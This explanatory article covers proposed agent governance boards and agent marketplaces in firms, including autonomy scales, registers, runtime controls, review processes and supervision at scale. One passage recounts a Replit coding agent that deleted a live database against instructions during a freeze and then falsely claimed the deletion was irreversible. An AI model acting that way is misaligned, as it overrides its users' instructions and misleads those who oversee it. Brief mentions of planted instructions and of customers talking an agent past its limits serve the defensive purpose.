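# Agent governance boards and agent marketplaces: two proposed institutions for autonomous AI in firms

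## What are agent governance boards and agent marketplaces, and why are they proposed?

Consultancies, software vendors and researchers have proposed agent governance boards and agent marketplaces for firms that run AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through software tools towards a goal, with limited human direction. The board would be a group of people inside the firm who decide which agents may run. The marketplace would be a catalogue from which staff or customers obtain agents that somebody has already checked. Most writing on both consists of recommendations, and few publications describe a working example.

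### A refund agent, and the words for governing it

When a customer tells a retailer that a parcel never came, an ordinary chatbot would reply with the returns policy, while an agent can look up the order, check the courier's record, work out that a refund is due, send the payment and write to the customer. McKinsey's *Seizing the agentic AI advantage*, a consultancy report from about mid-2025, describes a hypothetical call centre where agents spot delayed shipments and failed payments by themselves, issue refunds, reorder items and change account details, and people handle the exceptions. McKinsey projects that such a centre could resolve up to 80 percent of common incidents without a person.

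The retailer must decide how much of this the agent may do alone. An agent's *autonomy level* is how far the firm lets it act before a person must approve. This differs from what the agent is able to do. For example, software that can send a $5,000 refund might have permission to send only $50. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) builds a five-step scale on this distinction and ties each step to the accountability the organisation is willing to take on. The choice of level depends a lot on whether the firm can undo a mistake. It can reverse a coding agent's change to a software repository, but not a wrong command to an industrial chemical process. Refunds fall in between, since a retailer can ask for its money back but usually won't want to.

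*Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* (2026) gives a second scale that is easier to apply to the example. The illustrations in the right-hand column below are not from the paper.

| Level | What the agent may do | The refund agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| L0 Observe | Retrieve, summarise or explain, changing nothing | Finds the order and summarises the complaint |
| L1 Draft | Recommend, while a person carries out the action | Suggests a refund, which a clerk then makes |
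| L2 Prepare | Set up the action for a person to approve | Fills in the refund, which a clerk releases |
| L3 Bounded execute | Carry out reversible or low-risk actions within policy and budget | Pays refunds of up to $50 |
| L4 High-autonomy execute | Carry out high-impact work, if the firm explicitly accepts the risk, monitors continuously and can roll back | Settles claims of any size, including thousands at once after a failed delivery run |

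An agent can have different levels of autonomy for different tasks. The refund agent might refund lost parcels on its own but only make suggestions when a customer disputes the quality of the goods. In *Keeping control as AI agents gain autonomy*, a TechRadar opinion piece, the chief product and technology officer of the software firm Basware argues for setting autonomy task by task. An agent would move up from adviser to independent operator as it builds a good track record, and back down if that record worsens.

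Each agent also needs an *owner*, a named person in the firm who answers for it, here perhaps the head of customer service. An *agent register* is the firm's list of its agents, with the owner, purpose and permissions of each. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), which is about small and medium-sized companies, lists a register first among its minimum governance measures and asks for two owners, one on the business side and one on the technical side. It also advises against running an agent under a shared system account or permanently under an employee's identity, because if the refund agent logs in as a clerk, nobody can tell afterwards which of them paid a refund. The paper cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 68 percent of organisations could not clearly distinguish human activity from agent activity.

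Finally, a *runtime control* is a rule that software enforces when an agent tries to act. If the payment system rejects any refund above $50 from this agent, the limit holds regardless of the agent's reasoning. Instructing the agent never to exceed $50 is much weaker, because the model may misapply the instruction or a persistent customer may talk the agent out of following it. *AGL-1* (2026) lists other controls of this kind: allowed and forbidden tools, checkpoints that require a person's approval, and mechanisms for interrupting an agent or rolling back what it did. The Basware executive makes the same point about invoices, arguing that an agent's need to read a supplier's record is no reason to let it change the supplier's bank details. Bain, another consultancy, likewise wants firms to enforce agents' permissions in real time as well as monitor their outputs.

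### The two institutions

An *agent governance board* is a standing group inside a firm that decides which agents may run, with what access and autonomy, and when to withdraw them. In the example, the board sets the $50 figure or the rule by which the head of customer service may choose it. The software vendor JumpCloud, in *What is an Agent Governance Board (AGB)?*, proposes filling the board with senior people from IT, legal, risk and security. JumpCloud contrasts it with the change advisory board, a committee that reviews planned changes to systems in many IT departments, often weekly. The agent board would mostly set limits in advance, and agents would then act within them without asking.

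Firms and writers use many names for such a group, and the name doesn't always show what the group does. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (2025), an academic review, describes "governance boards or committees" that audit agents and approve major changes to what they can do. In the charter template of *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a "Governance Council" sets the autonomy level for each class of task and the value above which a person must review an action, which is very close to the definition above. McKinsey's "strategic AI council" fits that definition less well. It brings together business leaders and the heads of HR, data and IT to set direction, coordinate investment and track value, and it would be unlikely to decide something like a refund limit. "Hub" can even mean software, as in the SAP example below. The company's board of directors is a separate body. MinterEllison's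 *Governing AI agents from the boardroom*, a law firm's advice to directors, argues that no board would let a human workforce operate without reporting lines and authority limits, and that directors should apply the same standard to agents. Directors might well respond by setting up an agent governance board, but they wouldn't sit on it.

An *agent marketplace* is a catalogue from which users obtain agents that its operator has admitted. It is internal if the firm runs it for its own staff and external if a third party runs it. Deloitte states the idea most clearly, in an undated article whose endnotes run to July 2025. It compares the marketplace to an app store and gives the example of a compliance team that automates its regulatory reporting with an agent the firm has already vetted for security. Each agent would carry labels for function, department and risk level, and administrators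 could see who uses which agents. A second business unit could then use the existing refund agent, including its limits, instead of building its own.

An agent marketplace can be internal or external. Deloitte's internal version is a catalogue that needs no prices or competing sellers. The external version can be a true market, where outside developers publish agents and firms buy or subscribe to them. Deloitte says that the agent-software companies CrewAI and LangChain, along with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, appear to be betting on marketplaces. Both versions differ from an *open registry*, a public site where almost anyone can publish agent components for others to install. These components are often *skills*, which are packages of written instructions, frequently with scripts, that give an agent a new ability. A registry that admits nearly everything lacks most of the benefits for which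 Deloitte recommends a marketplace.

A firm can also have both institutions. Someone has to decide what goes into an internal marketplace, and a governance board is the obvious choice.

### Where the proposals come from

Neither proposal seems to have a founding text. A handful of searches of the web, the news and the preprint literature found the exact name "agent governance board" only in the JumpCloud glossary entry, last updated in March 2026. This suggests that the term is not established, though so few searches cannot rule out other uses. JumpCloud also has a commercial interest in the subject. It says in the entry that an AI policy becomes easier to enforce once a firm has moved its identity, access and device management onto a single cloud platform, which is the kind of product it sells.

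McKinsey and Deloitte both start from a concern about the number of agents in firms. McKinsey warns of "agent sprawl". Tools that need little or no programming let any team make an agent, so redundant and unsupervised agents multiply across departments, as software scripts did when robotic process automation was popular. Deloitte describes nearly the same problem, with teams building agents in isolation that duplicate one another's work or pass salary details to agents that shouldn't have them. McKinsey proposes a council and formal policies on autonomy and oversight, while Deloitte proposes a catalogue that admits only agents that meet its rules. Neither compares firms with and without its remedy, and both earn money by helping clients put such remedies in place.

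*TRiSM for Agentic AI* and the 2026 papers on autonomy scales and registers cover agents inside companies, and they mostly treat a board or council as one component among many. Other academic papers design institutions for whole economies of agents. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) borrows the separation of powers from political theory, dividing legislation, execution and adjudication so that no single agent or subsystem can write the rules, act on them and judge the result. *AgentCity* (2026) implements this scheme as software contracts on a blockchain and sets out a pre-registered experiment with 50 to 1,000 agents. Its conclusions are conditional on the experiment confirming them.

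These designs do not support the case for boards in firms. In *Governance by Design*, Ruan (2026) is concerned with agents that meet on the open internet, across organisations and with no one in charge. Inside a company, engineers define the agents' roles and there is a central point of control, and Ruan judges existing governance frameworks "broadly adequate" for that setting. A retailer with a refund agent already has an owner, a payment system and an off switch, which are most of what Ruan finds missing.

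### Why a new body? The tool-and-coworker argument

*The Emerging Agentic Enterprise* (Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues, November 2025), a report by MIT Sloan Management Review and the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), makes the fullest case for new arrangements inside firms. BCG sponsored the research, employs three of the five authors and sells advice on the subject. This is a reason to look closely at whether the survey counts support the report's advice, though not a reason to distrust the counts themselves.

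Ransbotham and colleagues argue that agents resemble both tools and workers. Firms own their tools, expect them to behave predictably and treat failures as defects. Workers have their own judgement, so firms manage them through contracts, incentives and supervision. Firms own agents too, but agents' output is unpredictable enough that they need oversight like staff. No single department is equipped to manage them, since IT understands deployment, HR understands supervision, and finance and legal have other relevant expertise. Ransbotham and colleagues therefore recommend that IT, HR and business units regularly negotiate what agents may decide, and that firms create an "HR for agents" function to test, evaluate and retire them. They also recommend setting up central governance hubs before deploying autonomous agents. Their example is SAP's "generative AI hub", which is closer to a runtime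 control than to a committee because it is a software platform that connects applications to language models and applies common security, privacy and compliance rules.

The evidence comes from a spring 2025 survey of 2,102 respondents from more than 21 industries and 116 countries, and from interviews with 11 executives. The survey found that 35 percent of organisations had adopted agentic AI (systems that can plan, act and learn on their own) within two years, and another 44 percent planned to deploy it soon. Generative AI, which produces text and images, took three years to reach 70 percent adoption. In the survey, 76 percent of respondents said they see agentic AI as more like a coworker than a tool.

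"Adoption" is used loosely here. The report's caption for its series on traditional AI counts organisations "piloting or deploying" it, and the press release from BCG (2025) describes the 35 percent both as companies that have "begun using" agentic AI and as companies "already exploring" it. The figure may well include companies with a single trial. *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's annual survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), is newer and uses a stricter measure. It reports that 40 percent of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion are scaling agents, up from 27 percent a year before, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22 percent. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, that survey drew 1,719 responses in May and June 2026, and no more than 12 percent of all respondents said they were scaling agents in any one business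 function. If the need for a board or a catalogue is growing anywhere, it is growing in large firms.

The argument relies too heavily on the 76 percent figure, which measures how people talk about agents, not whether supervision designed for staff works on them. Only 10 percent of respondents agreed that AI systems in their organisation had decision-making authority in spring 2025, and 35 percent expected it within three years. (The 250 percent growth in AI's decision-making authority cited in the report is the expected growth in the share of respondents who agree with that statement.) Agents that needed supervising like coworkers were therefore still largely a forecast. The refund agent needs a spending limit either way because it can move money, and so would a new clerk or a badly written script.

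In *Agentic AI at Scale*, by MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG, 69 percent of a panel of experts agreed that holding agentic AI accountable requires new management approaches. Another 25 percent disagreed, some of them calling the idea "AI exceptionalism". Jai Ganesh of Harman International, a maker of audio and car electronics, gives one of the better arguments for the majority view. He says that the limits on human staff are largely implicit and rest on judgement, whereas an agent needs explicit rules and thresholds. For example, a clerk would notice that a tenth refund to the same address in a month is odd, but someone would have to write a rule for an agent to catch it.

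Ben Dias, chief AI scientist at the airline group IAG, accepts the coworker comparison but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that managers already delegate to people whose thinking they can't fully predict, and keep accountability through clear boundaries and monitoring, so an agent is a new kind of team member within a system that works. Amit Shah of Instalily.ai says more bluntly that "true governance starts with a name, not a framework." On this view, the head of customer service can write the refund rules, and a new committee mainly makes it easier for people to shift blame. The panel disagrees about whether writing those rules takes more than one department's knowledge. It probably doesn't for a $50 refund, but the case for a group is stronger when an agent handles customer records, payments and contracts at once.

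According to UDN's *AI 投資效益逐步顯現 BCG：近半數企業已透過 AI 創造實質價值*, a Taiwanese news report on BCG's Applied AI Index 2026, 42 percent of companies expect to let agents make decisions with real autonomy by 2030, while 5 percent have full governance and controls for agents today. Gibson (2026), who covers the same launch in *AI is changing enterprises, and already driving value*, lists the six controls BCG has in mind, including clear ownership, human review, and testing with a way to shut an agent off. The list does not include a board, and a firm could have all six controls without one, but someone would still have to decide how strict the controls should be.

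The main argument for boards is that one group with authority over every agent would keep permissions consistent and could withdraw an agent that no department wants to give up. The main argument for marketplaces is that staff will use safe agents if those are the easiest to find, and that the firm will then know which agents it is running. The chief doubt about both is that people will go around them. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) predicts that staff will skip any registration step that a person must perform or, where the step becomes a bottleneck, run their agents outside the control altogether. Others doubt that a committee can keep pace with software, that checking an agent once reveals much about its later behaviour, or that anyone will be clearly accountable when an approved agent causes harm.

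## What would an agent governance board decide, and how?

Only a handful of companies have published how they decide which agents may run and with what powers. Singapore's government has also issued guidance, and researchers and consultants have proposed methods. Together, these sources cover most of the steps a board would take, from registering an agent to retiring it. None compares firms that follow such a procedure with firms that don't, so how much harm the procedure prevents is unknown.

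### What Singapore asks of firms

Singapore's minister for digital development launched the government's guidance on AI agents in Davos on 22 January 2026. The guidance is for firms that buy agents as well as firms that build them, according to the ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, wrote the guidance and revised it in May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, but firms remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

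The current version of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) has four parts. A firm should first assess how likely an agent is to go wrong and how bad the result would be, and limit its tools, data and autonomy to match. It should then divide responsibility among its teams and decide which actions need a person's approval. It should test the agent before release, roll it out gradually and monitor it afterwards. Finally, it should tell users what the agent can do and whom to contact when it fails, and train the staff who work with it.

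IMDA suggests that "key decision makers", who may be company directors, executives or heads of department, define the permitted uses of agents, the limits on their data access and the process for escalating problems. It does not specifically ask for an agent governance board, but a board could do this job.

### Registering the agent and sorting the request

The procedure would start with an entry in the agent register. For the refund agent, the head of customer service would register as its owner and list its purpose, model, tools and permissions. IMDA now recommends that firms issue every agent's identity and permissions from one central system, so that they can spot anomalies and remove unneeded identities. The January version of its guidance recommended a unique identity for each agent but no central catalogue. Both versions allow a firm to tie an agent's identity to a department. Requiring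 a named person is stricter and probably better, because the firm then knows whom to call if refunds go wrong at night.

The owner should also explain why the job needs an agent. Under *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026), a proposed method for deciding on agent deployments, the record would have to name a credible alternative, such as ordinary automation or service by people. The refund agent could well fail this test. If most claims only require checking that the courier has marked the parcel as lost and that the order cost less than $50, a few lines of ordinary code could pay them more cheaply and predictably. The agent would then be useful only for messier claims, such as those where the courier's record contradicts the customer's account.

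The firm must then decide how closely to review each request. *AI Risk Management Needs a Better Model* (Mills, Bickford and colleagues, BCG, 2026) argues that firms with hundreds of AI systems cannot give them all the same review. When firms try, low-risk requests take attention away from risky ones, and frustrated teams bypass the process. The article proposes that the team requesting an agent fill in a short online form. Software would then assign the request to one of four review lanes, depending on how bad a failure would be, whether the firm has seen a similar use before, and whether it already has suitable safeguards.

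| Lane | Typical request | Review | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-service | An assistant that summarises internal meetings and drafts follow-up emails | No approval needed; the team follows standard practice and the firm lists the project; hours | At least 75% |
| Trust but verify | Extending an approved customer chatbot to a new product line | A quick check of what has changed; days | Up to 20% |
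| Strategic review | An assistant that drafts credit memos for small-business loans | Experts from several functions test the system and set safeguards; no time given | 5–15% |
| Prohibited | An agent that starts transactions without approval, using a newly adopted model and external data | Refusal, often under a policy written in advance | None given |

These shares are estimates, and Mills and colleagues offer no data for them. They say self-service could "conceivably" cover three quarters of requests, and expect strategic review to take more than its eventual share at first. Even at the eventual share, a firm that received 400 requests a year (an invented figure) would need to do between 20 and 60 strategic reviews, and the upper end is more than one a week. This doesn't include supervising the agents already running, which is a separate and harder problem.

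The sorting depends on answers from the team that wants the agent. If the team forgets that the courier's tracking data comes from outside the firm, its request would get a lighter review than it should. A board could guard against this by checking a random sample of the self-service requests.

The refund agent also shows that the boundary of the prohibited lane is unclear. It pays customers without approval and relies on the courier's external data, so if it ran on a newly adopted model, it would match Mills and colleagues' example of a prohibited agent almost exactly. They would prohibit the agent in their example partly because it lacks effective safeguards. A firm that can enforce a low spending cap could therefore reasonably send the refund agent to strategic review, but a person would have to decide.

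### Reviewing abilities and access

Reviewers need to know the agent's abilities, because these limit what it could do if its controls failed. *Separating Capability from Permission*, by researchers at ExxonMobil, ranks ability on a scale from C1, a model or tool that returns results when called, to C5, a system that can run a whole operation by itself. The ranking applies to the whole system, and reviewers who assess each component separately can miss what the components can do together. In one of ExxonMobil's own systems, each component agent could complete a task defined by someone else, which is C3. Together, the agents could take a request to "find and fix data gaps", diagnose the cause and launch the repair, which is C4.

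Reviewers can usually work out what an agent can do from its list of tools. This doesn't work for agents that operate a computer and browser directly. IMDA notes that such an agent can do anything a person could do with them, so "browser" on a tool list covers a very wide range of actions.

The review of access covers the data and systems the agent would use. IMDA treats the ability to change data as riskier than the ability to read it, and irreversible changes as riskier than reversible ones. In its assessment, access to outside systems makes a failure worse, because the agent could leak data to them or overload them, and more likely, because outsiders could plant instructions in what the agent reads.

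The refund agent must read orders and courier records, write to the payment system and send email. It doesn't need customers' stored card numbers or the power to edit orders. It also reads messages from strangers, some of whom will want money they aren't owed. IMDA recommends giving an agent the minimum access it needs, with limits that software enforces. Employees also shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves, so a clerk who may refund up to $50 shouldn't be able to set up an agent that refunds $100.

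Agents built into purchased software are harder to review because the firm sees less of how they work. In one of IMDA's case studies, MSD, a drug company with 75,000 employees, says that by default it confines each vendor's agents to that vendor's own platform. MSD reasons that a vendor will have tested its agent there, but perhaps not on actions that cross into other companies' systems. This gives up some useful automation, but MSD doesn't have to inspect software it cannot see into.

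### Choosing the autonomy level

The board next decides how much of this ability the agent may use alone. Two published scales each have five steps. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines each level by the role left to the user, while the "Allowed Autonomy Level" in *Separating Capability from Permission* sets out what the firm authorises and what its staff must still do.

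| Step | Feng and colleagues: the user's role | Allowed Autonomy Level: the human role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator: the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request | A1, "hands on": a person calls the agent for one small task at a time |
| 2 | Collaborator: user and agent share the planning and the work, and the user can take over | A2, "instructions on": the agent advises and people act |
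| 3 | Consultant: the agent leads and asks the user for preferences and direction | A3, "eyes on": the agent acts under supervision, with approval, reversibility or another safeguard for its actions |
| 4 | Approver: the user only resolves blockers and signs off consequential actions | A4, "mind on": people set goals and limits but don't approve individual actions |
| 5 | Observer: the user can watch the logs and press an emergency off switch | A5, "mind off": people set policies, and the agent makes decisions within them |

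A register entry that just says "level 4" is close to useless, because the same number can mean different things on the two scales. At step 2, Feng and colleagues' agent carries out tasks, while an A2 agent only gives advice. At step 4, their user still approves consequential actions, while at A4 nobody does. A refund agent that pays refunds of up to $50 on its own and passes larger claims to a clerk is at step 4 for Feng and colleagues. It could be A3 if the firm supervises it and has a way to limit the damage from a wrong refund, and otherwise it is A4. On the scale from *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents*, described earlier, it is L3.

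A second problem with using Feng and colleagues' scale for customer service is that they define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which for a refund is the customer. Customers would approve every refund, so their approval wouldn't protect the retailer. To use the scale here, a board would have to replace "user" with "the clerk who supervises the agent". The ExxonMobil scale avoids this problem because it describes the role of the firm's own staff. Feng and colleagues' scale is better suited to designing how a person and an agent work together, which was its main purpose.

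*Separating Capability from Permission* also gives a procedure for choosing a level. Reviewers first rate the agent's ability, which sets the highest level they may consider. A C3 agent can't go above A3, for example. They then use the firm's existing risk questionnaires to judge whether the risk is acceptable, and move to a lower level if it isn't. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the firm should redesign the system before using it.

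ExxonMobil gives two examples from its own operations. The system that repairs gaps in drilling data is C4, but the company runs it at A3 because a bad repair could corrupt other data. The second system answers engineers' questions using about 20,000 field reports a year. It could act under supervision, but the company lets it only advise because nobody can check its conclusions against an independent record, and engineers can't undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well. The two cases show that a large company applied the framework and held back capable systems. The paper also claims they demonstrate the framework's effectiveness in managing risk, but it gives no incident figures from before or after.

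Dayos, which sells automation software, makes the choice task by task. In another of IMDA's case studies, it describes scoring each type of request to its own IT helpdesk on how bad an error would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles password resets and similar requests, which make up 60 percent of tickets, without an engineer. For another 30 percent, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent does not touch the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes. The question about review is a useful addition to the ExxonMobil approach, because requiring approval achieves little if nobody has time to read the requests.

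Singapore's guidance does not settle the refund agent's level. IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that can require a person's approval, but elsewhere it describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount. The board could defend either reading for a $50 refund and would have to choose one.

### Evidence and the decision

The owner has to show that the agent does the job and stays within its limits. Overall accuracy is weak evidence that it stays within them. Cuneo and colleagues warn that an average can hide a small set of unacceptable errors. An agent could handle 99 percent of refunds correctly and still pay twice whenever the payment system is slow to respond. Cuneo and colleagues also want testers to state each test's claim, method, pass mark and the version tested. In their banking example, testers interrupt the connection after a payment has gone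 through and check that the system looks up the payment's status before trying again. The refund agent should have to pass the same test.

Sure (2026) argues in *CAGE-1*, an independent technical report, that logs can prove what happened but not that a control held when an action was about to take effect. Sure wants firms to make the agent attempt forbidden actions, confirm that the control stops them, then replay the attempts under changed conditions. For the refund agent, a tester would request a $60 refund and check that the payment system rejects it. The tester could then add a clerk's approval and check that the same refund goes through.

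IMDA recommends testing the whole workflow repeatedly and in realistic conditions, because an agent can behave differently when given the same input. In one of its examples, Google and three Singapore agencies tested an agent that helped people apply for social assistance, including whether it would leave out personal details that an application didn't need. In a significant number of cases it included them. In its reasoning log, it sometimes judged the details relevant and sometimes assumed it had to pass on everything it had. A test that checked only whether the application was complete would have missed this.

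Feng and colleagues propose that developers write an "autonomy case", an evidence-based argument that an agent will act at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. An outside body would check the case and issue a certificate. A firm's own board could ask for the same document. The paper's method for measuring autonomy runs an agent without assistance, then adds human involvement until the agent passes a benchmark. That method is less helpful because it measures how little help the agent needs, which is closer to ability than to permission, even though Feng and colleagues argue that the two are separate.

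After reviewing the evidence, the board can approve the agent, approve it with limits or refuse it. Sure adds two other outcomes, sending the agent back for repairs and continuing to monitor it. Cuneo and colleagues argue that approval requires technical evidence; permission under law, contract and company policy; and an accountable person who accepts the remaining risk. None of these can substitute for another. The board would then approve an "operating envelope" that lists permitted actions, accounts, tools, spending limits and an expiry date. An autonomy level only summarizes this envelope. In Cuneo and colleagues' example of a fictional bank, the first decision allows engineers to build and test a bill-paying assistant but not to release it. If the assistant later passes, customers must still approve each payment.

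### How limits change the possible loss

For an agent that moves money, a board can estimate how much the firm could lose before anyone notices a fault:

exposure before detection = value per action × actions per hour × hours until detection

Suppose the head of customer service asks for an agent that can pay up to 50 refunds an hour, of up to $100 each. Suppose also that staff would take eight hours to notice a serious fault. The board approves the agent with tighter limits. These numbers are invented.

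| | Requested | Approved | Effect on exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest refund the agent may pay alone | $100 | $50 | Divides it by 2 |
| Refunds per hour | 50 | 20 | Divides it by 2.5 |
| Hours until detection | 8 | 2 | Divides it by 4 |
| Exposure before detection | $40,000 | $2,000 | Divides it by 20 |

Of the board's three changes, faster detection helps the most but is the least certain. The payment system can enforce the first two limits as runtime controls, while detection within two hours depends on a working alert and a person who responds to it. If the alert fails and detection again takes eight hours, the exposure rises to $8,000. A daily ceiling on total refunds of, say, $4,000 would limit the loss to that amount even if nobody were watching. According to IMDA, Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, uses this kind of limit for its payroll agent. Before each monthly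 run, the HR director sets a maximum for the whole bank transfer, and hardware blocks anything outside the authorised limits.

Under these limits, if 50 eligible claims arrive every hour, the agent can pay only 20, and clerks must handle the other 30. The head of customer service might reasonably ask the board to keep the rate of 50 an hour and rely on faster detection, which would put the exposure at $5,000. The formula makes it easy for the board to discuss the trade-off between exposure and the clerks' workload.

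The formula assumes that every refund is wrong and as large as the cap allows, so it gives the worst case for a sudden and total failure. Slow failures can cost more. If one refund in 20 is wrong, the firm loses $50 an hour at the approved rate, which is unlikely to trigger an alert. If the agent runs day and night and the problem would only be found in an audit held every two weeks, the firm can lose $16,800, more than eight times the exposure in the table.

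The formula leaves out some harms. An agent that refuses genuine claims has an exposure of zero, since no money leaves the firm, but the customers are worse off. The agent might also email one customer's address to another, which the retailer can't undo, or believe some groups of customers less readily than others. The formula also covers only one agent, and Cuneo and colleagues note that agents that depend on the same services can fail together. A board could use the formula to compare spending limits, but it would need separate tests for privacy, fairness and wrongful refusals.

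### Changes, suspension and retirement

An approval applies to the agent that the board reviewed, and agents change often. IMDA's May version lists events that should trigger a new review, including a new model or modified tool, a change in how the business uses the agent, odd or worsening behaviour, and new legal requirements. It suggests a light review for small changes such as rewording a prompt, and a full one for a new model or a different level of autonomy. Feng and colleagues would likewise require a new certificate when an agent gets a new tool or works in a new environment, with a faster process for minor updates.

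This only works if the firm knows about the change. If a vendor replaces the model behind its agent without telling customers, nobody will request a review. IMDA recommends that firms require transparency from vendors and settle each side's obligations in the contract, which could sensibly include notice of model changes. At PwC Singapore, the team that built an internal report-writing system watches for model changes itself, so users don't have to.

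Cuneo and colleagues propose that a firm may narrow or suspend an agent's activity as a protective response, but must make a new decision before expanding it. They add that a lack of incidents counts in the agent's favour only if the firm's monitoring would have caught them. For example, if the head of customer service asks to raise an agent's refund cap after six months with no known incidents, the board should first ask how many wrong refunds the audits could have found.

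Suspending an agent has to be faster than approving one, so the owner and the security team should be able to stop the refund agent without waiting for a board meeting. The board would then decide whether it may return. IMDA recommends that firms build ways to take agents offline, have a fallback ready, and make an agent's actions fail by default when the person who should approve them can't be reached. Stopping an agent can interrupt a payment, so someone has to check which refunds went out and which customers are still waiting.

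Retiring an agent is the step with the least guidance. Sure includes the ability to retire an agent among the tests for whether it is ready to deploy. At a minimum, the firm would need to cancel the agent's credentials, keep its records for later disputes and hand over its open cases. It would also need staff who can still do the work. IMDA warns that people may forget how to perform a process by hand once agents have taken it over. A firm in that position can't easily withdraw an agent even when it should.

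### Who sits on the board, and how much power it has

These sources contain much more about the decisions than about the group that would make them. Which arrangement works best is mostly a matter of argument and probably depends on the firm's size.

JumpCloud's list of board members includes IT, legal, risk and security, but no one from the departments that use the agents. Cuneo and colleagues would have the owner and a technical architect lead each assessment, with help from operations, engineering, security, privacy, risk and compliance. People from customer service know what a suspicious claim looks like, and they will notice if a limit makes the agent useless. But an owner who leads the assessment is judging their own project, often with a target to meet. As a reasonable compromise, the owner could present the case and answer questions while others decide, and someone from customer service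 who doesn't work for the owner could still have a seat. Each added function makes meetings slower and harder to arrange, so smaller firms may prefer two or three permanent members who call in specialists.

The board could report to the chief information officer, who understands the systems and can switch agents off, but in many firms is also responsible for getting agents into use. A chief risk officer or general counsel is under less pressure to deploy agents. However, they may know less about the technology, and they have a reason to refuse because they are more likely to be blamed for a bad approval than for rejecting a useful agent. A board that reports to the chief executive can overrule any department, but it will get little of the chief executive's time. For a retailer with a few agents that handle money, the risk officer seems the better choice, provided that technical staff can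 suspend agents on their own authority.

A board that can only advise may be ignored when a department badly wants an agent that reviewers think is unsafe, which is the main argument for a veto. However, an advisory board keeps responsibility with the agent's owner. PwC Singapore has a similar arrangement for its report-writing system, whose owner remains accountable for its use while a technology risk team advises on controls and access. People check the system's internal reports before using them, so there is less need for a veto. A veto is easier to justify for an agent that pays refunds to people outside the firm, though the owner should still be accountable for how the agent runs after approval.

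A firm could also choose between one central board and a board in each business unit. Unit boards know the work better and can decide faster, but they can't see how their agents interact with those of other units. In an IMDA example that closely fits the retailer, a customer support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a revenue protection agent blocks refunds above a certain amount. Two unit boards could each approve a sensible agent, with the result that one agent promises customers refunds that the other blocks. A central board is more likely to catch this conflict because it sees both agents in the register.

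MSD's arrangement suggests a way to combine the two. The company has defined five levels of agency for the whole firm. Agents at the lower levels go through a light process, those in the middle go through its existing AI impact assessment, and those at the top go to enterprise architecture review where appropriate. Before allowing the higher levels of autonomy, MSD is also building software to enforce policies while agents run. At the retailer, a central board could keep the register, set the refund cap and review any agent that can pay money, and customer service could approve agents that only draft replies.

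## Can a board supervise agents that act thousands of times a day?

A board that meets once a month will see very little of what its agents do. This is the core of Bain's criticism of how firms govern AI. Bain describes most existing controls as "documents and meetings", such as intake assessments, governance forums and requests to architecture review boards. It argues that these help but don't scale to hundreds of agents acting thousands of times a day. It wants the controls written as code in the platform that runs the agents, which can apply a rule to every action without relying on someone remembering to check a policy document. Bain gives no data for this argument, but simple arithmetic supports it.

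### The load on reviewers

Suppose the retailer now has 300 agents, each changing six times a year, and its board reviews 20 cases at each monthly meeting. These numbers are invented, but six changes a year isn't high. Chevron's chief data and analytics officer told Ransbotham and colleagues that model updates arrive "every couple of months", and an agent's prompts and tools change too.

changes that need review = 300 agents × 6 changes = 1,800 a year

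changes the board can review = 12 meetings × 20 cases = 240 a year, or 13 percent

The board would have to meet 90 times a year to see every change. Even then, a three-hour meeting would leave nine minutes for each one.

Sorting requests by risk would help a lot. If 5 to 15 percent of the changes needed full review, as in the review lanes described earlier, the board would see between 90 and 270 a year, close to what it can handle. But those shares were estimates for new requests. Singapore's guidance recommends a full review when an agent gets a new model, and Chevron receives new models every couple of months.

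The retailer could also review changes in batches. If all 300 agents run on the same model, the board could treat a model update as one change. Software could rerun every agent's tests overnight and list the agents whose results got worse, and the board would review only those. This depends on every agent having tests that someone trusts, which take a lot of work to set up.

Individual actions are a much bigger problem than changes. Suppose each agent takes 1,000 actions a day and a reviewer needs two minutes to check each action. A reviewer working six hours a day can check 180.

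| Share of actions a person checks | Checks per day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 300,000 | 1,667 |
| 1 in 100 | 3,000 | 17 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 300 | 2 |

The retailer therefore can't have people check more than a small fraction of what its agents do. It has to decide which actions people check, and software has to select them.

### Rules in software, exceptions for people

The usual reply to the scale objection is to divide the work. The board writes the rules, software enforces them, and people see only the exceptions. The refund agent's $50 cap already works this way. Bain proposes similar hard limits on an agent's spending, running time and consecutive tool calls. For irreversible or high-stakes actions, the agent would state its plan and wait for a person to confirm it.

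Bain cites a 2025 incident on Replit, a platform for writing software, to show why agents need close watching. A coding agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, against repeated instructions, then falsely told the developer that the deletion couldn't be undone. A permission that blocked deletions would have prevented the damage. Because an agent's own account may be wrong, as it was here, a firm should build its list of exceptions from the payment system's records.

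This division of work deals with most of the volume, but it makes the board depend on whoever turns its decisions into code. Suppose the board decides that a clerk must approve any refund above $50, and an engineer codes this as a $50 cap on each payment. An agent handling a $90 claim could then pay $45 twice without approval. The log would show no breach because the code allowed both payments, but the board meant $50 per order. Bain argues for coded rules because they apply to every agent every time, but a coding mistake would also affect every agent every time.

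Most board members can't read the code, and the engineer can't be sure what they meant. One practical solution is for the board to approve worked examples together with the rule:

- A single refund of $50 goes through.
- A refund of $51 goes to a clerk.
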